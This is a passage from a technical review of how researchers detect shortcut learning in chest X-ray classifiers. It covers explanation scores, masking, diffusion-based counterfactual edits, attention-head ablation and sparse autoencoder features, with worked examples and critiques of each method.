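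For each confound, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. Explanations from 70 models of each kind served as training data for the second classifier, which had to decide whether an explanation came from a model with the shortcut. Its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is guessing. In theory, the classifier's lowest possible loss, in bits, is

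loss = 1 − D

where D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the explanations of the two kinds of model differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because real classifiers rarely reach the lowest loss.

The table gives their scores for integrated gradients on each collection. dSprites contains flat shapes and 3dshapes contains rendered solid ones.

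| Images explained | dSprites, square | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked class, with confound | 0.902 | 0.872 | 1.00 | 0.994 |
| Marked class, without confound | 0.837 | 0.857 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Other classes, with confound | 0.916 | 0.682 | 1.00 | 0.984 |
| Other classes, without confound | 0.590 | 0.610 | 1.00 | 0.984 |

On 3dshapes, the second classifier recognised nearly every model with a shortcut, even from heat maps of images that had no confound and belonged to an unrelated class. The researchers saw nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person. On dSprites with the square, however, explanations based on influential training images scored higher overall (0.887) than heat maps (0.799) or concepts (0.715).

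These results show that an untagged image can sometimes reveal a shortcut, but they do not give the engineer a practical test. The second classifier learned from 140 models in which the researchers had planted the same confound. An engineer with a single pneumonia model has no such training set and does not know which confound to plant. A score of 1.00 shows that the two kinds of map differ consistently, but not that they highlight the square. A model that recognises one class by its square may learn less about shapes, which could change its maps of every image.

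Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues. When they replaced the heat maps with pure noise, the measure for known confounds was still 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps. Their own score fell to 0.512, close to guessing. Yet Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images have a similarity below 0.00023. The formula for structural similarity may explain the conflict:

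SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / [ (μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂) ]

The μ terms are the averages of the two maps, σₐ² and σ_b² are their variances, σₐ_b is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. If the attributions are tiny compared with these constants, the result is close to 1 whatever the maps show. Similarity scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies scaled their maps in the same way. Comparisons within Adebayo and colleagues' table are safer, since the same procedure presumably produced every number.

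### Confounds without a tag

Newer experiments vary what researchers plant and how. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs at random points in speech labelled "happy", so an explanation could not succeed by always highlighting the same place. A chest X-ray experiment could vary the position of its tag in the same way. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, 2025) goes further and generates the entire image, using abstract shapes that resemble lung nodules and have adjustable features such as roundness and edge sharpness. Since the researcher also sets the rule that links these features to the label, the correct reasons for a diagnosis are known as well as the wrong ones. However, the images are less realistic than X-rays because they have no ribs, heart or hospital markers.

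*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* studied a confound that cannot be pasted onto an image, the patient's sex, in classifiers that detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in CheXpert. The researchers varied how strongly sex was associated with effusion in the training data. Their method, OSCAR, compares three models: the one under examination, one trained to detect effusion on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex.

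OSCAR divides each model's heat maps into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution in every image, and takes the median rank of each region over the test set. If the examined model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex model. Some resemblance is innocent, because both models may need to look at the lungs. The method therefore also calculates partial correlations, which can discount whatever the balanced model shares with the other two. In the standard formula, with T for the examined model, S for the sex model and B for the balanced one, this is

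r(T, S | B) = [ r(T, S) − r(T, B) r(S, B) ] / √{ [1 − r(T, B)²] [1 − r(S, B)²] }

If the three correlations are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in the order they first appear, the partial correlation is 0.4 / 0.69, or about 0.58. Some of the original 0.7 came from regions that matter for effusion anyway.

The paper reports that its correlations varied with the strength of the association in the training data and could distinguish localised confounds from diffuse ones. OSCAR doesn't require anyone to see the cue or draw a box around it, a clear advantage over looking at heat maps one by one. But it needs a label for the suspected attribute on every training image, so someone must first suspect that the model is using an attribute such as sex. Its evidence is also correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and two models can use the same region of the chest for different reasons.

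## Tests that edit the radiograph: masking, removal and synthesis

A heat map can suggest that a model uses a hospital marker, but testing this requires editing the marker, and some of the resulting change in the score may come from the editing itself. The engineer therefore needs a control edit of the same size, shape, fill and border sharpness that leaves the marker and the signs of disease untouched. Suppose that blanking out a marker lowers the log odds of pneumonia by 3.0, while blanking out equally large patches of empty background lowers them by 0.4 on average. About 2.6 of the drop is then due to the marker. DeGrave and colleagues used random patches as this kind of control when they swapped markers to test COVID-19 models.

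### Chest X-rays without lungs

The crudest edit hides a whole region. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, took 93,203 images from PadChest, along with lung outlines that another program had drawn, and prepared five versions of the collection:

- the full image
- the image with the lungs hidden along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around the lungs hidden, which also covers the heart
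- the lungs alone
- the rectangle alone

They trained a separate DenseNet-121 on each version to recognise an enlarged heart, pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung).

All five models scored well on test images with the same masking as their training images. Their AUCs for effusion ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. The lowest AUC for pneumonia was 0.74, from the model trained and tested without the rectangle containing the lungs and heart. A logistic regression that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the edges of the image seem to contain more information about the diagnosis than those three facts do.

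Training a model on images without lungs shows that the rest of the image contains predictive information, but not that an ordinary model uses it. The model trained on full images provides more direct evidence, because for every condition it did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone. With only the lungs visible, its performance was close to chance or below it for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia. When the researchers enlarged the mask over the lungs, performance on most conditions fell fastest only after the mask covered most of the image.

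This model clearly depends on something outside the lung outlines, but not necessarily on a confound. Masking the lungs along their outline leaves the heart visible, and may leave part of an effusion visible too, because effusions collect around the lung. Lungs shown alone on a blank background also look unlike anything in the training data, which could by itself lower the score. Sourget and colleagues describe their method as a way to evaluate the risk of shortcut learning, and call for further analysis to establish whether shortcut learning is present.

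On images from ChestX-ray14, the models trained without lungs had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63, as would be expected if they had learned imaging practices specific to the Spanish hospital. However, the external test used full images, so the test images differed from the training images both in coming from a new hospital and in including the lungs.

The researchers also computed SHAP maps. In one patient with a pacemaker, the map for an enlarged heart highlighted both the pacemaker and the heart. In images without lungs, it highlighted areas at the edge of the image for no apparent reason. Unlike the pacemaker, these areas would give an engineer little to act on.

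To check whether a doctor could still recognise disease in the masked images, the researchers showed 75 test images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask followed the lung outline. So the models were probably not relying on ordinary signs of disease in these images, although the test used one reader and a small sample, and a network may detect fainter signs than a person can.

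### A chest drain lies in the right place

Masking cannot show whether a classifier relies on a confound inside the lungs. A chest drain for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) runs through the area where a radiologist looks for the disease, so whether the mask covers the lungs or everything else, it never separates the drain from the signs of disease. For the same reason, a heat map that is bright over the collapsed lung may look reassuring even though the model has responded to the drain.

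*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found this confound without a heat map. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The researchers then labelled the test images for drains and measured an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

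About 80 per cent of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues stress that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas one with a drain is usually harmless. If pneumothoraces with and without drains had been compared with the same negative images, the overall AUC would be 0.91, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent.

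Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found the same pattern in CheXpert and also varied the amount of training data. With 4,000 training images, the AUC was 10.4 percentage points higher with drains than without. With 24,000 images from the same hospital, both scores improved, but the difference was still 8.0 points.

Drains can also distort comparisons between groups of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that pneumothorax classifiers performed significantly differently for men and women when the test images had drains at their natural frequencies (p < 0.001). The difference was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the frequency of drains (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut causes much of the gap between the sexes, though a non-significant difference is not necessarily zero.

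These comparisons all involve different patients, and Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) warn in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that other differences between the groups could explain such gaps. None of the negative images in Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' tests had a drain, so the model was never tested on patients whose lung had re-expanded while the drain was still in place.

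### Removing the disease and keeping the drain

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, created such patients artificially with a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. After t steps, the noisy version of an image x₀ is

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls towards zero as t grows. A network learns to estimate the noise, so it can start from a noisy image and clean it up a little at a time. A text prompt such as one describing a normal chest can steer the result.

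RadEdit adds two masks to this process. The edit mask marks the pneumothorax, and the keep mask marks the drain. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it. Inside the edit mask, RadEdit exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

ε = ε_without + w(ε_with − ε_without)

with w = 15. Elsewhere it uses the estimate without the prompt. It then restores the original content inside the keep mask. The area outside both masks may still change slightly, which avoids the hard borders that appear when an editor may alter only the marked region.

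The keep mask is necessary because the generator has learned from the same biased hospital data as the classifier. When Pérez-García and colleagues tried an editor without masks, a prompt to remove the disease could also remove the support devices. An engineer who used those images would see the pneumothorax score fall and might conclude that the classifier was relying on the lung rather than the devices.

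RadEdit removed the pneumothorax but kept the drain, and the classifier produced false positives. Removing the signs of COVID-19 while keeping the differences between hospitals, including the markers, gave a similar result. This is stronger evidence than a gap between groups of patients, because the edited image retains the patient's own anatomy. However, the method assumes that the disease and the confound mostly occupy different areas, but a drain often passes through the air pocket that the editor has to remove.

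Weng and colleagues instead change the confound and leave the disease alone. Their method, FastDiME, starts by adding a moderate amount of noise to the radiograph. As a diffusion model removes the noise, a separate network that recognises pacemakers or drains guides it to add or remove the device. Penalties keep the image close to the original, and an automatic mask restores areas that have barely changed. The researchers then compare the diagnostic model's outputs for the original and edited images.

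FastDiME needs labelled examples of the confound, but it doesn't need a person to draw masks. Weng and colleagues used it on pacemakers in CheXpert and chest drains in ChestX-ray14. *MedDiME* (2026), a newer method that edits a compressed version of the image, was tested on CheXpert only by removing pacemakers. The evidence for this type of edit therefore comes mainly from large, recognisable devices rather than a hospital's lettering.

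### Letting the classifier choose the change

An engineer who does not yet suspect a particular confound can use the classifier to determine what to change in the radiograph. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues do this in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and rebuild an image. The encoder E turns the radiograph x into a short list of numbers, z = E(x), called the latent code, and the decoder D turns the code back into an image. Neither network is trained on diagnoses.

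The method then takes the gradient of the classifier's output f with respect to the code, moves the code along it and decodes the result:

z_λ = z + λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z

x′_λ = D(z_λ)

A positive λ raises the prediction and a negative one lowers it. Suppose the code had only two numbers, 0.6 for the size of the heart and 1.0 for a pacemaker, and the gradient was 0.2 and 0.5. With λ = −1, the code becomes 0.4 and 0.5. The decoder would draw a somewhat smaller heart and a half-faded pacemaker. From the fading, an engineer could see that the classifier might be using the pacemaker as a shortcut.

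The program searches for the value of λ at which the prediction has fallen by 30 per cent and the value at which it has risen by 5 per cent. It joins the images between these two values into a short animation. It can also produce a heat map by recording, for each pixel, the largest change from the unshifted reconstruction.

The method can only show features that the decoder can reproduce. Cohen and colleagues used a code of 4,608 numbers for an image of about 50,000 pixels. Much larger codes produced spotty changes that did not clearly alter the disease, while very small ones lost details such as the ribs. A small hospital token could presumably be lost in the same way, and then no value of λ would reveal it.

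One of the two radiologists who viewed the animations and heat maps was sure that the model sometimes predicted pneumothorax "just because there is a chest tube". The heat maps for pneumothorax also barely overlapped with experts' outlines of the disease, even though one of the models had an AUC of 0.78. Cohen and colleagues note that the outlines could be wrong or that the model could be using another disease. They did not remove the tube and rerun the model, so the radiologist's remark is still a hypothesis, which an edit like Weng and colleagues' could test.

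### The latching score and a detector for the confound

Looking through animations is slow, and two viewers may disagree. Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, therefore proposed a number, the Spurious Correlation Latching Score:

SCLS = |d(x) − d(x_cf)|

Here x_cf is a counterfactual image, which reverses the classifier's diagnosis, and d is a separate detector that gives the probability that the confound is present. If d falls from 0.95 to 0.15 when the diagnosis changes from sick to healthy, the score is 0.80. The counterfactual has removed the confound, which suggests the classifier relied on it.

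Kumar and colleagues generated their counterfactuals with a CycleGAN supervised by the classifier. They tested two spurious features. The first was a black dot they had added to most pneumonia images in one collection, and the second was real medical devices in a subset of CheXpert where most patients with pleural effusion had one. For each feature, they compared an ordinary classifier with one trained by a group-robust method, which gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss, such as pneumonia patients without the dot.

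Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, used the detector while generating the image as well as for scoring it. At each step of a diffusion process, their program adjusts the image to reduce

L = λ_c L_class + λ_d L_det + λ_p L_perc

The first term pushes the classifier towards the opposite diagnosis, the second penalises a change in the detector's output for the confound, and the third keeps the image similar to the original. The λ values set the balance between them. Without the detector, the program tends to make the easiest edit, which for a biased classifier is to add or remove the dot. The second term penalises that edit, so the program has to change the diagnosis another way.

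| Study and comparison | Score for the dot | Score for devices |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, ordinary classifier | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Kumar and colleagues, group-robust classifier | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Fathi and colleagues, no detector guidance | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Fathi and colleagues, detector guidance | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The first two rows describe different classifiers, so the lower score is evidence of less reliance on the shortcut. The last two rows describe the same classifier and differ only in the generator. The score of 0.06 therefore shows only that the generator left the dot unchanged, and the classifier may still rely on it. The version without the detector is more useful for finding a shortcut, while DeCoDEx is meant to show which signs of disease the classifier uses besides the shortcut.

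It is less certain that DeCoDEx achieves this for the dot. Its edits reversed the classifier's decision in every image and nearly always left the dot in place. Yet the same classifier labelled only 8 per cent of real healthy patients with a dot as healthy. Replacing diseased lungs with normal ones is therefore unlikely to have reversed every decision by itself, and some of the reversals probably came from other alterations. Fathi and colleagues acknowledge minor changes throughout the generated images.

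The detector's errors also affect the score. Kumar and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 1.0 for the dot but 0.82 for medical devices, which vary in shape and position. A low score can mean that the device is still in the image or that the detector wrongly classified it as present.

### Adding a disease with RoentMod

Like markers and devices, one disease can act as a shortcut for diagnosing another if sicker patients tend to have both. Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod to test for this. It takes a real radiograph and a short text prompt, such as one for a mass in the right upper lung, and generates a version of the same chest with that finding. It combines two existing image generators without further training and takes less than two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

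A radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist checked 800 edited images without knowing the prompts. They judged about 93 per cent realistic. When the researchers mixed edited images with real ones, the figure was 97 per cent. The requested finding was present in 89 to 99 per cent of cases for enlarged heart, edema, pleural effusion, pneumonia, hernia and lung mass. Emphysema was present in only 76 per cent of cases and lung nodules in 70 per cent, and the researchers dropped both from the later tests.

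The researchers also used three networks that measure image similarity to check whether the edited image still looked like the same patient. In all three, an edited image was closer to its original than to another person's radiograph. Results differed on whether it was closer to the original than a real follow-up image of the same patient was.

Cooke and colleagues then added one disease at a time to radiographs without any findings and tested four published models. Because the models' probabilities are not directly comparable, they converted each prediction to its percentile among that model's predictions for the whole collection. All four models changed their predictions for diseases not named in the prompt. The foundation model ElixrB showed large increases of 58 to 75 percentile points for pneumonia and edema. Ark+, another foundation model, changed least overall, but adding a lung mass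 raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 points.

Some of these changes in prediction may be correct, because many of the images did show an enlarged heart. Radiologists saw one in 92 per cent of the images that were supposed to show only edema, and in 35 to 50 per cent of those for each other condition. The researchers excluded images with unintended findings only if those findings were outside the eight they were studying, so the extra enlarged hearts remained. They reported how often the radiologists saw each combination of findings, and the predictions can be judged against those rates. It is harder to explain in this way why predictions for hernia rose when edema was added.

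Percentiles can also make a small change in a model's output look large. If a model gives nearly all patients a hernia probability between 0.001 and 0.003, a rise from 0.001 to 0.003 moves a patient past almost everyone else without affecting any decision.

Cooke and colleagues added 136,000 synthetic images to the training data of a model that otherwise used only images from the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC on PadChest improved for five of six findings, including a rise from 0.784 to 0.898 for hernia, but fell from 0.841 to 0.833 for lung mass. The new model reacted less to unrequested diseases, but the edits introduced a weak shortcut. Because each synthetic image had been made to show a single finding, the model tended to underestimate one finding when another was present. The experiments did not involve hospital markers, so they do not show whether any of the four models relies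 on them.

### When the edit itself moves the prediction

The main objection to all these tests is that the edit itself may make the region abnormal. A black rectangle, a blurred border or a faint trace left by the image generator may change the model's output even if the model ignored the original feature.

A classifier can infer the diagnosis from the size or shape of the mask itself. Sourget and colleagues showed this with a glaucoma model that was given only the optic disc from photographs of the retina. When they enlarged the masks in only one class, the AUC reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. On a chest X-ray, a mask that follows the lungs preserves their outline, which an effusion or an enlarged heart can alter. A rectangular mask removes most of this information, although its size and proportions still vary with the patient.

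Generated images need a different control, which is the original radiograph passed through the generator without the edit. Cohen and colleagues ran their classifiers on these unedited reconstructions (λ = 0). Reconstruction alone lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.12 for patients with the disease and 0.04 for those without. For one model, the average prediction for patients with an enlarged heart fell from 0.70 to 0.50. An engineer who compared a counterfactual with the original radiograph instead of the reconstruction would attribute a drop caused by the autoencoder to the removed feature.

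The same concern applies to RoentMod, because Cooke and colleagues compared real images with generated ones. Both foundation models tended to predict edema whatever disease the researchers had added. This could be due to a shortcut, unrequested edema in the images or a slight haze from the generator. Running the original images through RoentMod with a prompt for a normal chest would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers warn that generated images may contain subtle changes that human readers cannot see, so a realistic appearance does not rule out an effect of the generator.

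Weng and colleagues controlled for editing artefacts by testing the same edits on different models. They prepared three training sets in which 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the diseased patients had the device. In the last set, the device was equally common in both classes, so it could not help predict the disease. They then gave all the resulting models the same pairs of original and edited images. If the edit has a larger effect on models trained on more biased data, artefacts alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The effect on the model trained on balanced data also gives a rough idea of how much the edit itself contributes.

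This control requires retraining, so someone who has only a finished model cannot use it. They can still remove the device from some images and add it to others. If the model uses the device as a shortcut, removing it should lower the prediction and adding it should raise it. There is no obvious reason for general damage to the image to shift the prediction in opposite directions.

### Differences between datasets and differences the classifier uses

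The differences a generated image can show depend on what guided the generator. DeGrave and colleagues trained their CycleGAN without the classifier, so its images could show any difference between COVID-positive and COVID-negative radiographs. Cohen and colleagues used an autoencoder that has no information about the diagnosis, so the direction of change comes entirely from the classifier's gradient.

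Even then, the classifier does not necessarily use every feature that visibly changes. The generator has learned which features usually occur together, so adding one may also add another, as when adding edema with RoentMod also enlarged hearts. In Kumar and colleagues' method, the classifier supervises the generator, but discriminators also compare the results with real images of sick and healthy patients, so the counterfactuals reflect both the classifier and the data. Their group-robust classifier had much lower latching scores with the same kind of generator and the same data, so the discriminators alone do not explain why the ordinary classifier's counterfactuals changed the dot.

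An engineer can find out which of several changes mattered by undoing them one at a time. In the linear model from earlier, the score is 2 × lung + 5 × marker − 4, so an image with lung = 0.5 and the marker present scores 2. If the generator clears the lung and removes the marker, the score falls to −4. Pasting the original marker back into the generated image raises the score to 1, so the marker accounts for 5 of the 6 points. Restoring the cloudy lung instead raises it only to −3. In a deep network, the two contributions need not add up to the total, so the engineer should try restoring the features in both orders.

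## Evidence from inside the network: attention heads and learned features

Editing a radiograph can show that a classifier relies on a marker, but not which part of the network carries information about the marker to the diagnosis. To find that part, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They usually study either attention heads, which are built-in parts of a transformer, or sparse features, which a second network extracts from the activations. Studying either can show that a network encodes a marker, but not, on its own, that the diagnosis depends on it. Some published claims do not distinguish between the two.

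### How an attention head works

A vision transformer turns each patch of the radiograph into a list of numbers. The common model ViT-Base/16 has 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and one extra position, the CLS token, which gathers information for the final prediction. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, 144 in all, which move information between positions. To update the CLS token, a head computes a weight for every position i:

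aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q is a list of d numbers computed from the CLS token, and kᵢ is a similar list computed from position i. The weights add to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum Σ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is a third list that represents the content of position i.

Researchers say that a head "attends" to a patch when its weight is large, but that does not make the patch important to the diagnosis. A patch can have a weight of 0.9 without affecting the output if vᵢ is close to zero or if later layers don't use what the head passes on.

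### A head that attends to the corner

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched all 144 attention heads of a ViT-Base/16 for one that responds to text on chest X-rays. The network had been trained on ordinary photographs. Their 200 radiographs came from the public GitHub collection that also supplied DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-positive images.

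On a radiograph with the text "D CLINO" in the top left corner, head 10 in layer 8, which the paper calls L8H10, placed 34.6 per cent of its attention on a single corner patch. The highest figure for any other head was 12.4 per cent, and an even spread would give each patch about 0.5 per cent.

To count such cases, the researchers divided the average attention per patch in the top left corner (3 × 3 patches) by the average in the centre (6 × 6 patches), which they took to represent the lungs. They counted an image as affected if this ratio was above 2, as it was in 123 of the 200 images (62 per cent). The ratio averaged 57.5 in the affected images and 0.77 in the others.

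The ratio of 57.5 is so high partly because the central patches often receive almost no attention. In the affected images, the average corner patch had a weight of 0.0164, about three times an even share, so the nine corner patches together received about 15 per cent of the head's attention. The head placed 34.6 per cent of its attention on annotations in one radiograph, but the paper states that it does so in 62 per cent of images.

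It is also uncertain whether the head responds to text specifically. Affected images had more local contrast in the corner, but Muhumuza and Kalenzi don't report how many had text there. When they covered the corner with a uniform grey square, the head's attention to the corner rose, even though no text was left. This is a flaw in the edit, as they say, but it also suggests that the head responds to contrast of any kind, which fits their own name for it, "corner-contrast detector".

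For a cleaner edit, the researchers used inpainting, which fills the corner with texture from the surrounding pixels. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose 1.52-fold on average in the affected images and stayed about the same (0.99-fold) in the others (p < 0.0001 for the difference). So something in the corner does attract the head. But part of the rise in attention to the lungs is automatic, because the weights must add up to 1 and more attention was on the corner in the affected images to begin with. The paper describes no control in which the researchers inpainted an equally large area elsewhere.

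The pattern also appeared in another dataset and in other networks. The same head met the criterion in 79 per cent of 200 images from ChestX-ray14. Similar heads in two other vision transformers met it in 88 per cent (DeiT-Base) and 80 per cent (ViT-Large/16) of the original images.

### Why switching off the head had no specific effect

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then tested whether the head matters to a diagnosis. They used a different network, a ViT classifier fine-tuned on CheXpert to choose between four conditions and "no finding". They switched off L8H10 by setting its output to zero, then switched off two more heads as well. The table shows how often the predicted class changed.

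| Heads switched off | Affected images | Other images | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| L8H10, L7H2 and L9H3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Switching off attention heads changed some predictions, but no more often in images where the head had attended to the corner than in other images. In a second classifier, trained to detect pneumonia, switching off L8H10 changed only one prediction in 200 (p = 0.435).

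The researchers attribute these results to redundant encoding. They think many parts of the network carry the information about the text, so removing three heads leaves enough of it intact. They reject the idea that the signal is weak, because the inpainting experiment had confirmed it. But that experiment showed only that the corner affects the head's attention. It didn't measure whether the head affects the diagnosis.

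Alternatively, the classifier may not use the text. The original network was trained on photographs, without hospital codes or diagnoses, so the attention head cannot have developed as a medical shortcut. It may be a general contrast detector that the fine-tuned classifiers inherited but do not use.

A small example shows why switching off heads cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose three heads, h₁, h₂ and h₃, each output 1 if the marker is present and 0 if it is absent. One classifier computes 2 × lung + 5 × max(h₁, h₂, h₃) − 4. Another has the same heads but computes 2 × lung − 4. The researchers have found h₁ and h₂ but missed h₃.

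| Change to an image with the marker | Effect on the score, redundant copies | Effect on the score, marker unused |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off h₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off h₁ and h₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the marker from the image | −5 | 0 |

Only removing the marker from the image distinguishes the two classifiers. A decisive test would run the fine-tuned classifier on each radiograph before and after inpainting the text, then compare the change in its probabilities with the change from inpainting an equal area elsewhere. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had the inpainted images and the classifier, but they evaluated the inpainting only by its effect on attention.

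The result of inpainting would also bear on the researchers' broader claim that mechanistic auditing can find what behavioural testing cannot. If inpainting changed the diagnosis, a behavioural test would have found the shortcut, and if it didn't, there would be no evidence of a shortcut in those images. The researchers also fear that the text could begin to dominate the model's diagnoses when a hospital with different annotations adopts it. A behavioural test could check this too, by pasting the new hospital's text onto the radiographs.

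The null results are also less informative than they seem. The researchers chose L7H2 and L9H3 because their attention was concentrated on few patches, but neither head placed more than about 9 per cent of its attention on any one patch, and the paper gives no figures for their attention to the corner. The second ablation may therefore have removed only one head that responds to text. The samples are also small. Switching off L8H10 changed 6 of 123 predictions in one group and 4 of 77 in the other, so an approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −7 to +6 percentage points. The paper also does not report whether L8H10 still attended to the corner in the classifiers where the researchers switched it off.

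In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned every layer of the original network on 200 chest X-rays. The share of affected images rose from 61.5 to 62.5 per cent, and they suggest that fine-tuning may "entrench" the shortcut. But the average ratio of corner to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. Training on diagnoses seems to have changed the head little, as would also be expected if changing it did little to improve the network's diagnoses.

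### How a sparse autoencoder works

Attention heads are convenient to study because the architecture defines them, but a head need not correspond to a single concept. Neurons have the same problem. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that several neurons may represent one concept and that one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Networks probably have more concepts to represent than they have neurons, so they store many concepts as combinations of neurons, called directions.

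A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The input x is a list of activations, and f is a much longer list of features. The function σ sets nearly all the features to zero, for instance by keeping only the k largest. The second line rebuilds the activations from the few features that remain, and training minimises the error ‖x − x̂‖². When a feature is active, it adds its own direction, a column of W_dec, to the reconstruction.

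Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three concepts: a chest drain in the direction (1, 0), a wire in the direction (0, 1) and burned-in text in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could mean 3 units of drain and 4 of wire, or 5 units of text. An autoencoder limited to one active feature can represent this activation only as text. The method thus relies on the assumption that few concepts are present at once.

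The autoencoder learns its features without concept labels. After training, a person or a language model names a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a paper on general vision models, presents such features as a source of hypotheses that researchers can test by intervening on the model.

An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations well without learning meaningful features. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, using CT and MRI scans, not chest X-rays. They trained autoencoders on the activations of a medical image network and on those of a copy with random weights. Autoencoders for the random copy explained up to 91.5 per cent of the variation in its activations, close to the 94.1 per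 cent explained by the best one for the trained network. But when the researchers used features from the random copy to recognise anatomy, they got AUCs of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.91 using the trained network's full activations.

### Devices and wires in chest X-ray models

Several groups have looked for such concepts in models that process chest X-rays. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the vision-language model MedCLIP. On CheXpert images, the autoencoders' features were more interpretable than MedCLIP's own, and each came closer to representing a single concept.

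Many features remained obscure in a larger study. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, extracted 16,384 features from MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. The language model GPT-4o described each feature from examples. The researchers then scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict whether the feature would be active on new examples. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only 288 descriptions (1.8 per cent) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46 per cent) scored below 0.5. One of the clearest features, with a score of 0.96, concerned the placement or removal of chest tubes.

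Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the text that accompanied each radiograph, because they doubted it could interpret X-rays. GPT-4o would probably have given a poor description of a feature that responds to a hospital's lead letter, since reports rarely mention such letters. The 46 per cent may therefore include meaningful visual features that GPT-4o could not describe from text alone.

Bouzid and colleagues also tried to change MAIRA-2's reports by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, a technique called steering. Most of the resulting changes were unrelated to the feature. Even for the best feature, only 11.3 per cent of reports changed as intended without also changing in other ways. When the researchers strengthened a feature described as immediate notification by telephone, MAIRA-2 added a collapsed lung and a second pleural effusion to one report. If an engineer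 strengthened a "hospital marker" feature and the diagnosis changed, they therefore could not assume that the marker was responsible.

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with words instead of learned features. They used a model that matches images to text to score how well each radiograph matched each of thousands of words, then used linear regression to find the direction in the target model's activations that best predicted each word's scores. They ranked the words by the slope of the target model's output along these directions, much as TCAV does for concepts that an engineer supplies. When they asked a multimodal model to tell normal from abnormal CheXpert images, "wiring" was one of the top concepts. The images that activated it most contained pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads.

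Wiring is a plausible shortcut, because doctors attach wired devices to patients who are already ill. Janizek and colleagues confirmed similar findings on skin photographs by adding ink marks or changing the background, but they describe no such edit for the wires in radiographs, so "wiring" is still a hypothesis there.

Their use of slopes instead of correlations matters, however. Suppose a classifier uses only the lungs, and an engineer tests it on images from a hospital where most pneumonia patients have a particular marker. The predictions will correlate with the marker even though removing the marker would not change them. Janizek and colleagues recreated this problem with simple synthetic images. A feature that was evidence against the label in training was positively correlated with it in the test images. Their method correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect in 92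 per cent of 60 trials, while a method based on correlation did so in 18 per cent.

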